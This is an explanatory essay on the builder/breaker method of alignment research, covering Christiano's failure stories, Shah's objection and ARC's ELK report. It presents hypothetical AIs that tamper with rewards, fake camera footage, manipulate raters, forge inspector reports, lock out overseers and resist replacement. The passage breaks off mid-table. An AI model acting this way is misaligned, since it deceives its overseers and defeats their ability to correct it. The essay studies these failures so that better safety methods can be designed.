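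The builder and the breaker leave many details vague, like a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could formalize it if asked. If the breaker can't make a vague counterexample precise when the builder asks, the players have trusted their intuition too far and should be more careful.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives a counterexample to every method of training by feedback. Even if the feedback fits the behaviour that people want to teach, it also fits an AI that has learned exactly how people produce the feedback and aims to get good feedback by any means. Such an AI might tamper with the reward signal or manipulate the people who give feedback. The breaker objects that feedback alone can't rule this behaviour out, and Demski stresses that this isn't a prediction that it will happen. A good breaker would likewise object to a plan that relied on AI systems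 tampering with their rewards, because they might not do so.

Demski cites an answer to this counterexample from a paper by Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI gets feedback only on the situation it is in. If it tampers with its reward signal, it gets rewarded for tampering, so it can never learn from experience that tampering is bad. Everitt and colleagues propose giving feedback on other situations too, so that people could describe a hypothetical case of tampering and give it a low score. Demski thinks this is significant progress, but he objects that if people in one situation judge what the AI does in another, the AI might try to manipulate them. This is a new form of the same counterexample, so a builder who proposes any kind of training by feedback should have an answer to it.

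Sometimes the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection. Demski considers this a good sign for the proposal, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have produced a counterexample to the whole plan. The builder should then write a more detailed version so that the players can judge it properly. The breaker may have a vague but correct feeling that the plan is hopeless and be able to spot only small flaws. In that case they can rule out one version after another, although this is slow.

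### Shah's objection

A counterexample that applies to a whole family of methods saves a lot of work, but if the breaker makes it too general, it will apply to every method. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's essay *My research methodology*. He liked the approach, but he couldn't see how Christiano knew when a failure story was good enough.

Shah first asked about iterated amplification, which relies on AI assistants. By about 2016, people had pointed out that the method seemed to struggle with some tasks, such as translating between two languages when each assistant knows only one. Shah thought Christiano's later argument against the method mostly stated the same objection more clearly and generally. He wanted to know what had changed to make Christiano start working on a different algorithm.

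Christiano replied that he considers a story "basically plausible until proven implausible", which is a low bar. He thought it had always been possible to tell a failure story about iterated amplification. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes, and he didn't think it needed more fundamental additions until early 2018. His reasons were that he had moved to more applied work, that he hadn't yet worked out what a safe system required, and that there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. So even with a low bar for stories, a builder can take years to give up on a method because they can keep hoping to repair it.

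Later in the discussion, Shah raised his main objection. He asked Christiano to imagine training an AI that can take such a wide range of actions that its developers can't make it safe just by limiting what it can do, so they have to shape how it thinks. But even with AI assistants, they can't consider every situation it might meet, and any constraint they impose could misfire in one they missed. A proof that the constraint will never misfire would solve the problem, but Shah thought such a proof was close to impossible.

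He then wrote a story with blanks:

1. Developers train a model M to do a task X, using an algorithm A.
2. When they design A, they fail to consider a circumstance C.
3. The model learns a rule of thumb H, which works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C.
4. C happens, and the model fails.

Shah admitted that he usually couldn't fill in the blanks to defeat people with AI assistants, since they could presumably think of anything he could. He didn't claim the story was probable, but it seems to meet Christiano's definition of plausible because nothing known about the world contradicts it. Shah pointed out that human thinking has the same weakness. People have to learn afresh how to cope with something like COVID-19, and someone suddenly placed in a universe with different physics would die at once.

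If this story counts, every alignment proposal fails the paper test, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. Shah suspected that Christiano was using some unstated standard that excluded the generic story but allowed his own. Shah would find it hard to use the method himself without knowing that standard.

Christiano said he basically starts with the generic story, then tries to explain what about the rule H and the circumstance C causes the AI to kill you. The breaker has to say more than "the algorithm fails and then it turns out you die", even though such stories are certainly plausible. The builder can't keep asking for detail until the breaker has specified the entire model, because a model may have a billion parameters and filling them in one at a time would take far too long. Christiano therefore allows himself to demand more detail about any part of a story, but only a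 limited number of times. If the story holds up, he accepts it as plausible enough.

Christiano agreed that judging whether a failure story is plausible takes discretion. Shah said he didn't think they disagreed, but he still didn't feel he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions. He said this reflected his own abilities more than the quality of the method.

I think Christiano's reply answers the original objection. A breaker has to fill in the blanks in Shah's story, and for a good enough proposal that may be impossible. The reply also changes how to read "plausible until proven implausible", because the breaker has to explain how the AI goes wrong before the builder has anything to disprove. But Christiano gives no number for his limit on demands and no rule for choosing them, so two careful researchers could ask different questions about the same story and reach different verdicts.

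*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) recommends alternating between a builder step and a breaker step to train a sense of which proposals are promising. It also notes that scientists usually develop this sense by repeatedly testing their ideas against reality. Someone who practises only on paper doesn't get that correction, so they may become quicker and more confident without becoming more accurate.

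### Filling in Shah's blanks

Shah's template can produce a harmless story or a fatal one. Suppose the company uses surprise counts (A) to train its warehouse AI (M) to keep the shelves full (X). Nobody considers a flood that closes the main road for a month (C). Deliveries have always taken two days, so the AI has learned to reorder goods when a shelf is half empty (H), and the shelves go empty when the road closes.

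This story fits the template at every point, but it doesn't rule out the proposal, because the AI hasn't deceived anyone and isn't resisting correction. The company can see the empty shelves and retrain it.

Now suppose nobody considers what will happen when the AI can lock the doors and send messages in an inspector's name (C). During training, it could get a good report only by having goods on the shelves when the inspectors came. It learned to aim for good reports (H), and gradient descent didn't correct this because the aim didn't reduce its reward. If the inspectors rarely checked the top shelves, an AI that aimed for good reports would even earn slightly more reward than one that tried to keep every shelf full, because it would fill the lower shelves first. After the company gives it control of the doors and the email system, it locks the inspectors out and writes the reports itself.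 When the company tries to replace it, it interferes, because being replaced would end its good reports.

The builder can now ask why the AI didn't forge a report during training, when someone might have caught it. The breaker can answer that the AI had no access to the email system then. If the builder asks how the AI knows that a forged report will work, the breaker can answer that it has handled the company's records and can predict how people respond to them. The builder might also object that training would have produced an AI that cares about the shelves. That is possible, but the breaker only needs it to be plausible that training didn't.

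If the builder finds no contradiction, surprise counts fail the test. But the builder has learned something the generic story couldn't have taught them, which is that the proposal depended on the AI having no way to influence the reports except by stocking the shelves. The builder could give the AI staged chances to forge reports during training and penalise it for taking them. The breaker would then have to explain how an AI could get through that training and still be dangerous, perhaps because it can tell a staged chance from a real one.

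### A checklist for someone else's failure story

1. Did the developers in the story follow the proposal as the builder intended? If they cut corners, the story is about a different proposal.
2. Can you say what the model learned? "It behaves badly in a new situation" isn't enough.
3. Would that model do well in training? If another model would score higher or be easier to learn, ask why gradient descent didn't find that one.
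4. What would a well-behaved model do in the same situation? If nobody knows, choose a clearer test case.
5. Why is the result egregious misalignment or an uncompetitive system, and not a mistake that the developers could notice and fix?
6. Do any of the details contradict each other or something you know about the world? Ask for more detail where you have the most doubt, and decide beforehand roughly how many times you will ask.
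7. Are you objecting only because the story is strange or unlikely? In a worst-case test, you need a contradiction or an explicit assumption that excludes the story.
8. Would the same story defeat every proposal you can think of? If so, ask the breaker to explain what it is about this proposal that lets the failure happen.
9. Could the builder escape with a small change? If so, reject this version and test the revised one before you give up on the whole family.

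## Worked example: three ways of training on human judgement

In *My research methodology*, Christiano applies this test to three proposals. In all three, people judge an AI's work, and each new proposal is meant to avoid the failure story that ruled out the previous one. As an illustration, suppose a town wants an AI to plan the repair of an old bridge, and cameras film the bridge day and night.

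### Rating predicted videos

Christiano starts with human feedback, in which an AI looks for plans that people would rate highly after watching a video of the predicted results. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras would record after a series of actions. People can't watch a video for every possible plan, so a second network learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches for a series of actions with a high predicted rating, much as a chess program searches through moves.

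Suppose one plan is to repair the bridge. Its predicted video shows eight months of scaffolding and then a plain, sound bridge, and people would rate that video 7 out of 10. Another plan is to break into the computer that stores the footage and play a film of a handsome new bridge after three months. People would rate that video 9, so the planner chooses the second plan.

The AI has done exactly what its developers designed it to do, so the breaker doesn't have to assume that training went wrong. The breaker does have to assume that the predictor models the world more accurately than the raters do, but the developers want that anyway. A predictor good enough to plan a bridge repair may well be able to predict what the cameras would show if somebody tampered with them. Faked footage is also likely to get a higher rating than footage of the real bridge, because money and the strength of steel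 limit what the real bridge can look like, while faked footage has few limits.

Even a careful rater could miss the break-in, because the plan could have thousands of steps, each of which looks innocent. Christiano has considered having raters check that people stay in control of the AI, or judge whether the outcome is good, but he thinks neither would work. Raters can see only whether people appear to be in control, and the planner will exploit any gap between appearance and reality. To judge the outcome, raters would have to judge the whole world, far into the future, from a video.

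Shah's newsletter summary of the essay gives a version of the story without cameras. An AI writes a well-researched report on whether fetuses have moral status, and a rater who finds the research sound approves it. But the AI wrote the report because it had calculated that the report would increase partisanship and lead to civil war.

Both versions depend on plans whose purpose people can't work out. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* judged that people could still understand what the models of its day were doing by reviewing it directly. That is a good reason to expect human feedback to work for a while, but it doesn't change the worst-case verdict.

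The predictor must represent the break-in somehow, or it couldn't predict the film that follows, but the raters know nothing about the break-in. The next proposal tries to fix this by giving them help.

### Adding AI assistants

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to several copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer in one step, and the person uses copies of the new assistant on even harder questions. After many rounds, one assistant should be able to give the answer that an enormous tree of people and assistants would have reached.

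Christiano treats several other methods as variants of the same idea. In debate, each AI system can tell the judge what the other has left out. In recursive reward modelling, developers use human ratings to train assistants for the smaller tasks involved in judging, and those assistants then help people rate a more capable AI.

With any of these methods, the town's raters would no longer have to read the whole plan themselves. One assistant could check what each program in the plan does, and another could check who receives each email. Together, they might well find the break-in.

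The raters now have to trust the assistants, and one reviewer of the essay wondered whether this assumes the problem is already solved, since somebody has to align the assistants first. Another commenter, Ofer, turned this worry into a failure story. Suppose every possible assistant is either too weak to help make AI safe or too capable for anyone to check without another assistant. At some point developers will train a dangerous assistant and have no way to detect the danger. Ofer compares this to evolution. The first mammal was simple enough to be harmless but couldn't have helped make AI safe, humans might be able to help but aren't simple enough, and no animal in between seems to have been both simple enough and useful. Evolution wasn't a search for such an animal, but Ofer replies that AI developers don't know how to search for such an assistant either, at least while staying competitive.

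A builder could answer that the first assistant only has to help people check a slightly better one, which helps them check the next. The breaker would then have to explain where this chain fails. Christiano does so in his own failure story, which remains plausible even if every assistant is honest.

Christiano first distinguishes what people can get an AI to report from what it only uses internally. People can train an AI to predict what Alice will say next, because they can check the prediction against what she says. The AI may rely on a detailed picture of Alice's thoughts to make the prediction, but nobody can check that picture directly, and the AI may never learn to describe it. He calls such information inaccessible.

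In the failure story, an AI learns about the world by watching a huge number of videos. Gradient descent tries many possible accounts of how the world works and settles on a good one, perhaps a mixture of detailed physics and rough generalisations. This account predicts both what cameras will show and events that no camera films, such as which programs are running on the town's computer. Predictions about unfilmed events are economically useful and have no close substitute.

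One reader asked whether this meant that the AI deduces physics afresh every time it runs. It doesn't have to, because the finished AI can store its account of the world in its parameters. But it doesn't store all the work that led gradient descent to prefer this account to the alternatives. The assistants would have to redo that work to reach the same account by reasoning that people could trust.

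Suppose, for illustration, that training used a billion video clips. Assistants could split the question "does this account fit the clips?" in half repeatedly until, after about 30 rounds, each had one clip to check. That comes to roughly two billion questions for a single account, or two quadrillion if the search compared a million accounts. An assistant with a trillion adjustable numbers couldn't memorise all the answers. It couldn't work them out on demand either, because it would have to repeat the whole search whenever somebody asked.

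If the town refuses to rely on an account of the world that nobody can verify, it must give up the off-screen predictions, and towns that use them will get better results. If it relies on the account, the AI may choose a plan in which a computer out of sight takes over the cameras, and the assistants have no way to find out. So the method is either uncompetitive or open to the same deception as human feedback.

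In Shah's example, an AI learns a language by studying more text than any person or assistant could digest, and then seeks power whenever it works in that language. The overseers may be unable to detect this, however many assistants they have.

### How long the verdict on amplification took

Shah's example resembles the older objection about assistants who each know only one of two languages. Christiano's earliest memory of discussing that objection is from a workshop, probably in 2016. He thought at the time that the learning itself might happen inside the tree of assistants, who would go through the text, note its patterns and pass their findings upwards. He considered keeping such a learning process aligned a big and ambitious problem, but the objection didn't look to him like a refutation.

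Around then he also began to think amplification could at best supply an "enlightened prior", a well-considered starting opinion that evidence would update. He was still hopeful in mid-2017. After deciding in early 2018 that amplification needed new ingredients, he discussed the problem with colleagues at OpenAI. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, was never as worried, partly because he wanted a method good enough to work in practice. This test was more lenient, so he could accept much of the failure story and still keep the method.

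Christiano had to go through many examples before he felt confident about what an overseer needs to know for a system to be safe in the worst case. He also thinks he should have spotted a separate problem with very large trees of assistants in advance, but too many parts might have been broken for him to give each one enough attention.

Christiano's published writing lagged behind his thinking. Wei Dai, another commenter, noticed that when Christiano published his story about inaccessible information, he said he wasn't becoming more pessimistic about amplification, but then published a new proposal a month later. Christiano replied that the story covered the same kinds of hard cases as a post from a year and a half before, and that he had written it to make those cases clearer.

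Christiano says he basically had a failure story by the time he finished an early post about this kind of method. But when he replied to Shah, he still said it wasn't "super obvious" that the approach couldn't work, and he didn't think anyone had written up a very clean argument against it. So testing on paper may quickly reject one exact algorithm, while the whole family of methods remains suspect but not ruled out for years. This history comes from Christiano's memory of his own views, and he may have made the steps sound tidier than they were.

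### Searching for a guide that people can use

The problem with amplification is that gradient descent finds an account of the world that people can't use, and the assistants then can't reconstruct it. Christiano's next proposal, imitative generalisation, instead searches for an account that people can understand, perhaps with the help of aligned assistants, and use to make the predictions themselves.

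Christiano first called the idea "learning the prior". A prior is how likely someone considers a claim before looking at the evidence. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes his complaint that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior", meaning that they favour different explanations from the ones people would favour. In his version, the search looks for a guide Z, such as a text about how the world works, with the highest value of

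log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the guide. In the second term, x is a question about the training data, such as what a video will show next, and y is the correct answer. P(y | x, Z) is the probability people assign to y if they assume the guide is true. Σ means adding up over all the training examples. A guide therefore scores well if people find it believable and can use it to predict the data.

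Suppose all the footage of the bridge comes from June. According to one guide, the bridge is busy at eight in the morning because people are going to work. According to another, it is busy whenever the shadow of the church touches the first lamp-post, which in June happens at eight. Both predict the footage equally well, so the second term is the same. If people find the first guide a thousand times more plausible, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, and the search ranks it higher. The first guide will still be right in December, when the shadow has moved.

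People can't score millions of guides or answer every question about every clip, so the developers train networks to imitate their judgements. Once the search has found the best guide, people use it to answer new questions, and the developers train a network on those answers. This network trains on the same kind of questions it will face, so the developers don't have to rely on it generalising well from easy questions to hard ones.

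Christiano saw two large difficulties from the start. Finding a good guide might be much harder than training a network directly, which would make the method uncompetitive. The guide might also have to be long enough to fill a library, because a few pages of notes would only let people make human-level predictions. He hoped that debate or amplification could help people use a guide they could never read in full.

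If it worked, the guide would explain how the town's computers behave, in terms people could follow. The raters could then work out that a plan replaces the footage, even though no camera films the computer.

### The atoms story and its repair

Christiano left many details of imitative generalisation open, including what a guide looks like and how to search for one, so he looked for a story of failure that would apply to every version. In his story, the best guide describes the world entirely in terms of something like atoms, and predicts people, bridges and computers by simulating the atoms that make them up. It also includes a simple instruction for reading the video data from the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it.

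People can follow this guide with enough help, because each step is just a calculation. But the guide doesn't show which atoms make up a person or whether a program has taken over the cameras. To learn that, people would need a dictionary that connects the atoms with the things they care about.

The scoring rule doesn't reward the search for including a dictionary. The guide already predicts every frame, so adding a dictionary can't improve the second term. It can't raise the first either, because a guide with an extra claim can't be more probable than the same guide without it. If people think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular dictionary is correct, adding it lowers the score by about 6.9 points, and even if they were certain of it, the score wouldn't rise.

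Christiano had to withdraw this story, with "a temporary sigh of relief", because a computer can't fully simulate a world that contains it. It would have to keep track of every one of its own atoms, including those storing the simulation, and still have room for everything else.

The repaired version drops the complete simulation. The AI has to reason about some parts of the world at a high level, but its concepts could still be more detailed than ours or, more realistically, simpler than atoms but alien to us. A guide written in those concepts could predict the videos without giving people the information they want. The dictionary would again lower the guide's score without improving any predictions.

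The builder can object that people are judging how plausible the guide is, and they would surely prefer one written in familiar terms. This helps only up to a point, because the plausibility term counts once while the prediction term grows with every example. Suppose people find the alien guide 10^100 times less plausible, which lowers its score by about 230 points. If it gains just one millionth of a point on each of a billion clips, it gains 1,000 points in total and still scores much higher overall. The builder would do better to argue that human concepts predict the videos at least as well as any others. That might be true of many everyday events, but it is hard to see why it should hold for everything a very capable AI knows.

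Christiano agrees with readers who doubt that networks would ever learn anything as neat as a simulation of atoms, but he doesn't expect messier networks to be safer. He says a bigger and messier network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. A dangerous plan could rely on a part that people don't understand.

Christiano calls this the most exotic of his stories and includes it partly to show how far he will stretch the word "plausible". He concludes that something like it could probably happen, and that he has to improve or replace imitative generalisation. The story is about the "naive version" of the method, though, and he says there are many obvious ways to try to fix it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan that may or may not work. On that reading,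 Christiano has ruled out the most obvious ways to carry out the idea and shown what a better way has to deal with.

### Would people notice?

One commenter on the essay couldn't see how the atoms story leads to egregious misalignment. If people can use the guide to predict pixels but nothing else, they should notice that they can't predict the things they care about. They could then have the AI search for a better guide instead of using this one to judge plans.

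This is a good objection to the story as Christiano tells it. The town's raters would ask whether a plan leaves the cameras alone, find no answer in the guide, and stop. Nobody has deceived them, and a failure that people notice and correct doesn't count as egregious misalignment.

But sending the AI back doesn't help unless something else changes, because the same search with the same scoring rule would select the same guide. If the town keeps rejecting that guide, it ends up with no usable AI, while its competitors go ahead with models they don't understand. Imitative generalisation would still fail the test, this time for being uncompetitive. Christiano spells out this choice in his story about amplification but not here, which may be why the commenter found the ending unclear.

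The builder could change the scoring rule so that it also rewards correct answers to questions such as "is there a person on the bridge?" A dictionary would then improve the score. However, the developers can only include questions they can answer themselves. A dictionary that gives answers based on what is really there would do well on those, but so would one based on what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match until somebody tampers with the cameras, when the second dictionary would describe the bridge as intact even if it were damaged.

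With the second dictionary, the raters wouldn't notice anything missing, because they could ask about people, bridges and cameras and get sensible answers that had been right every time anyone checked. The commenter's safeguard works when the guide contains nothing about what people care about, but fails when its answers match what they would have believed anyway. For the story to end in deception, the breaker has to add such a dictionary and explain why training would favour it.

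Christiano later studied this mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* records a week's work with him on a small version of the problem, set in a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In its hard case, people supply all the questions and answers used in training, so the simplest way for the AI to answer is to first translate what it knows into the human picture of the world, which could leave out anything that doesn't fit that picture.

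## Worked example: training a model to report what it knows

ARC's December 2021 report is about how to make an AI use the honest dictionary. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to report what it knows, including what people can't check. They had no solution that works in the worst case. They proposed one training method after another and looked for a counterexample to each, so the report shows many rounds of the paper test on a single problem.

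### The SmartVault and its reporter

ARC's guarded diamond is in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which has many sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owners can watch the room on camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they build an AI to do it. The AI chooses its actions as in the human feedback proposal, by using a predictor to find a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly.

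It therefore has the same weakness. A plan that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal, or feeds a false picture to the camera, can produce a video that looks excellent.

But the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to forecast that video. If the owners could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest no, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

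Christiano and colleagues therefore picture the predictor as working in two stages. It figures out what is going on, then produces a video. Developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the results of the first stage to answer questions asked in ordinary language. The problem is to find a competitive way to train the reporter to answer honestly.

### What the breaker has to show

A reporter that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance hasn't failed at ELK. To win a round, the breaker has to argue for three things:

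1. The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case, since this shows that it knows how they use the words.
2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete that people can easily understand, and the case shouldn't be a borderline one.
3. It knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while reporting that the event didn't happen.

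Suppose the AI plans to swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond, and the reporter says the diamond is still in the room. If the model can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "still in the room", the breaker has met all three conditions. If the AI instead replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, people could argue about whether the original diamond was still there, so the breaker couldn't use that case.

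The breaker can still use cases where the model's picture of the world is very different from ours. In another of the report's examples, an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and somebody asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. Nothing in the AI's description stays the same from one minute to the next, but the AI should still say yes if the chair has just been sitting there. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with an identical-looking one, that answer would be plainly wrong.

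Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and they leave the third condition to human judgement. They expect to have made significant progress by the time anyone can seriously dispute whether a model "really knew". Relying on judgement seems reasonable while the failures are as blatant as a missing diamond. The lack of a definition would be a bigger problem for a builder who wanted to show that a method never fails.

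### Two reporters in the Bayes net test case

The breaker needs to say how the predictor works inside, and chooses a Bayes net. In a Bayes net, arrows show which variables depend on which, and each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its possible values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together, the rules give a probability for every combination of values. Inference means working backwards from the variables you have observed to the probabilities of the others. It can be very hard, because you have to find which hidden causes best explain what you saw.

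The breaker assumes that people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. As an invented example, suppose a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a thief takes the diamond, and that one thief in a hundred can fake the footage. The camera shows the diamond if nobody has taken it (90 per cent) or if a thief has taken it and faked the footage (0.1 per cent). A person who sees the diamond on camera should therefore put the chance of theft at 0.1 in 90.1, or about 1 in 900.

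The predictor's net might have variables for what is at each point in space and for the voltages on wires, but none for "the diamond". Suppose it predicts that, under a particular plan, a thief will fake the footage and take the diamond. It then assigns a probability close to 1 both to the diamond being gone and to the video showing it on its pedestal.

A reporter could answer a question about this plan in two ways. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To find the diamond, it searches the points in space for the one where the diamond is, then checks whether a person would describe that point as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". It reports that the diamond is gone. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports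 that the diamond is almost certainly safe.

So the direct translator gives the answer a person should believe, while the human simulator gives whichever answer they would believe. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, like the two dictionaries in the bridge example. A training method passes the test only if it produces something like the direct translator.

### Changing the training data

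**Easy questions.** The simplest method is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does. It may tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that people notice. The developers hope that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor must already understand the situation, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

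The human simulator is the counterexample. The training labels are people's judgements about videos and actions, which are what the human simulator computes. Both reporters score perfectly if every label is correct, but the human simulator scores better than the direct translator if people make a mistake, because it copies the mistake. The researchers mostly ignore labelling mistakes, because they see many promising ways to make them rare and because the method could fail even without any.

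"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says only that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, not that it would find the human simulator. In a worst-case test, that uncertainty is enough to reject the method.

**Labels from a human operator.** To tell the two reporters apart, developers need examples that would fool an observer, labeled by someone who knows the truth. They could have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened.

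Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator finds numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the same wrong answer and scores worse, while the direct translator answers correctly as long as the predictor has detected the tampering.

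The breaker responds by improving the human simulator so that it imitates a very thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. Perfect inference of this kind would take far too much computation, so the simulator does the best inference it can. It will miss some of the operator's tricks, but the breaker argues that the predictor will miss those too, so the direct translator will also get the answer wrong. If so, no training example favours the direct translator. Later, the AI corrupts the camera's memory in a way that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The improved simulator doesn't report the tampering, because even a very thorough person would have missed it.

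Christiano and colleagues admit that the claim that both reporters miss the same tricks has subtleties, which they return to when they consider computation time. AI assistants or imitative generalisation could teach the operator more, but the breaker can then describe a reporter that imitates the best-informed person the computing budget allows.

The developers' main options for collecting better data have now all failed in the same way. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* concludes that better data probably can't solve ELK, and that developers will probably need a loss that depends on the reporter's structure as well as its answers. The remaining proposals use losses of this kind.

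### Penalising complexity

These proposals are forms of regularisation. The developers minimise

answer loss + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer the training questions perfectly, so training will favour whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder's job is to find a penalty that is larger for the human simulator.

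Complexity looks like a good candidate. The human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world, including how all the concepts relate to one another, while the direct translator only needs a way to find each concept among the predictor's variables. The builder can increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. A direct translator for that question only has to find a few concepts, but the human simulator still needs the whole model.

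The breaker replies that the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the direct translator's depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. Suppose a reporter has to say how many people are in the room, and the predictor models physics at a lower and lower level. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the human simulator always has a complexity of 1,000 units, and the direct translator has a complexity of 300 units for each layer of abstraction between the human model and the predictor.

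| The predictor reasons about | Layers | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rigid bodies | 1 | 300 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 2 | 600 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 3 | 900 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 4 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Human simulator |

The reporters' answers are the same in the third and fourth rows. The developers see a perfect score both times, so they can't tell from the training results that they have the wrong reporter in the fourth. A narrower question only postpones the problem. If it reduced what the direct translator needs to 100 units a layer, the human simulator would need fewer units in total at the eleventh layer.

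Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't particularly realistic, and that nobody could add layers forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other mismatches could make translation just as complicated, and may already do so in existing networks. They expect essentially every penalty on complexity to fail in the same way.

They also give a more precise example in an appendix, set in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells. The predictor simulates every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects, such as one that always moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so an object with twice as many cells takes about twice as much to describe. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, and that description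 grows more slowly with the size of the objects. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator could therefore be more complicated than the human simulator. The Game of Life version makes the counterexample much harder to dismiss, because the researchers can write out both reporters as short programs and compare them part by part.

### Penalising computation time

The builder could penalise the time a reporter takes. The human simulator has to reason through a person's whole model of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up an answer that the predictor has already worked out.

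The breaker can try making the predictor larger again. If its Bayes net has 10 trillion variables, the direct translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer a simple question, and even a little work on each could add up to more work than the human simulator needs.

This time the builder can reply that the human simulator doesn't take a fixed amount of time, because the breaker has described it as doing the best inference it can. As the AI gets bigger, the human simulator may need more computation to keep up, while the direct translator can reuse more of the inference the predictor has already done.

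To keep the counterexample, the breaker has to assume that the inference needed in training isn't too hard. That assumption fails for some questions, since nobody can feasibly work out the original text of a well-encrypted message from the encrypted version. But such a question doesn't help the builder if the predictor can't answer it either, because then the direct translator couldn't answer it. The builder needs training questions that are hard to answer by reasoning as a person would from the video, but easy to answer by looking at what the predictor has worked out.

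Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. They can't rule out a clever set of questions that would give the direct translator a large enough advantage, and they leave this open for further research. The Alignment Research Center repeats this reservation in its list of counterexamples, where it assumes that the people questioning the reporter can't think of suitable questions but allows that someone designing the training method might find a trick for generating them.

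The builder may not need honesty to be the fastest strategy. The researchers would be happy if the reporter with the lowest loss used direct translation somewhere in its calculations, because they think the hardest part of the problem is finding any task for which direct translation is the best approach.

### Penalising dependence on late-computed variables

The computation-time penalty does not depend on where a reporter gets its information. The predictor first works out what will happen in the room and computes the predicted video last. A reporter that relies on the predicted video looks suspicious, because an honest one should be able to use the earlier variables that represent the diamond itself.

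The builder therefore lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce them. The builder also has to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which take very little computation to produce, and redo all the predictor's work itself.

This looks promising in a case where a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after the thief has gone. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also predicted the rip, because the rip determines whether a person would notice the theft.

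The breaker looks for a case where the order is reversed. Suppose a very competent thief rigs the camera at noon to always show the diamond on its pedestal. The thief plans to take the diamond at one o'clock, but only if nobody will be able to tell. At noon, the predictor hasn't yet inferred whether there will be a theft, but it has already inferred that nobody watching will believe there was one.

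A bad reporter can exploit this by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will believe it is safe. Here it stops at noon and reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator has to wait for the predictor to reach one o'clock. If a shortcut like this ever saves time on the training examples, training could produce a reporter that uses it.

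Christiano and colleagues express no particular doubt about this counterexample, but they still see some value in the idea. The bad reporter looks for real evidence about the diamond and evidence about what people will believe, so part of it may be doing direct translation. The researchers think it is plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that they could improve such penalties until a typical bad reporter had to be able to translate directly. Developers might then be able to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts.

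### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

The two reporters also differ in how closely each depends on one particular predictor. The direct translator might check whether a diamond is in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. If the developers rearranged the predictor's variables, its answers would become gibberish. The human simulator reads only the actions and the videos, so it would give sensible answers with any predictor that represents actions and videos in the same way.

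The builder therefore adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with. Christiano and colleagues justify this by explaining that if you already know how people think, you can learn a lot about the predictor from a dictionary between their concepts and the predictor's. The direct translator's complexity is partly a description of the predictor, so it is reasonable to penalize that complexity less.

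The breaker invents a reporter that memorises what the predictor should look like. Before answering, the reporter makes a random check that the predictor is the expected one. If it is, the reporter behaves like the human simulator, and if not, it outputs nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it avoids the new penalty.

The builder can object that memorising the predictor makes this reporter more complicated, but the breaker replies that even an enormous predictor can have a very short description. For example, a predictor that simulates atoms has a huge number of variables, yet all the atoms obey the same few laws. The table continues the invented example with four layers of abstraction, on the assumption that the ordinary human simulator works with 2^500 predictors. Its penalty is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is 500 units.

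| Reporter | Complexity | Penalty for working with many predictors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
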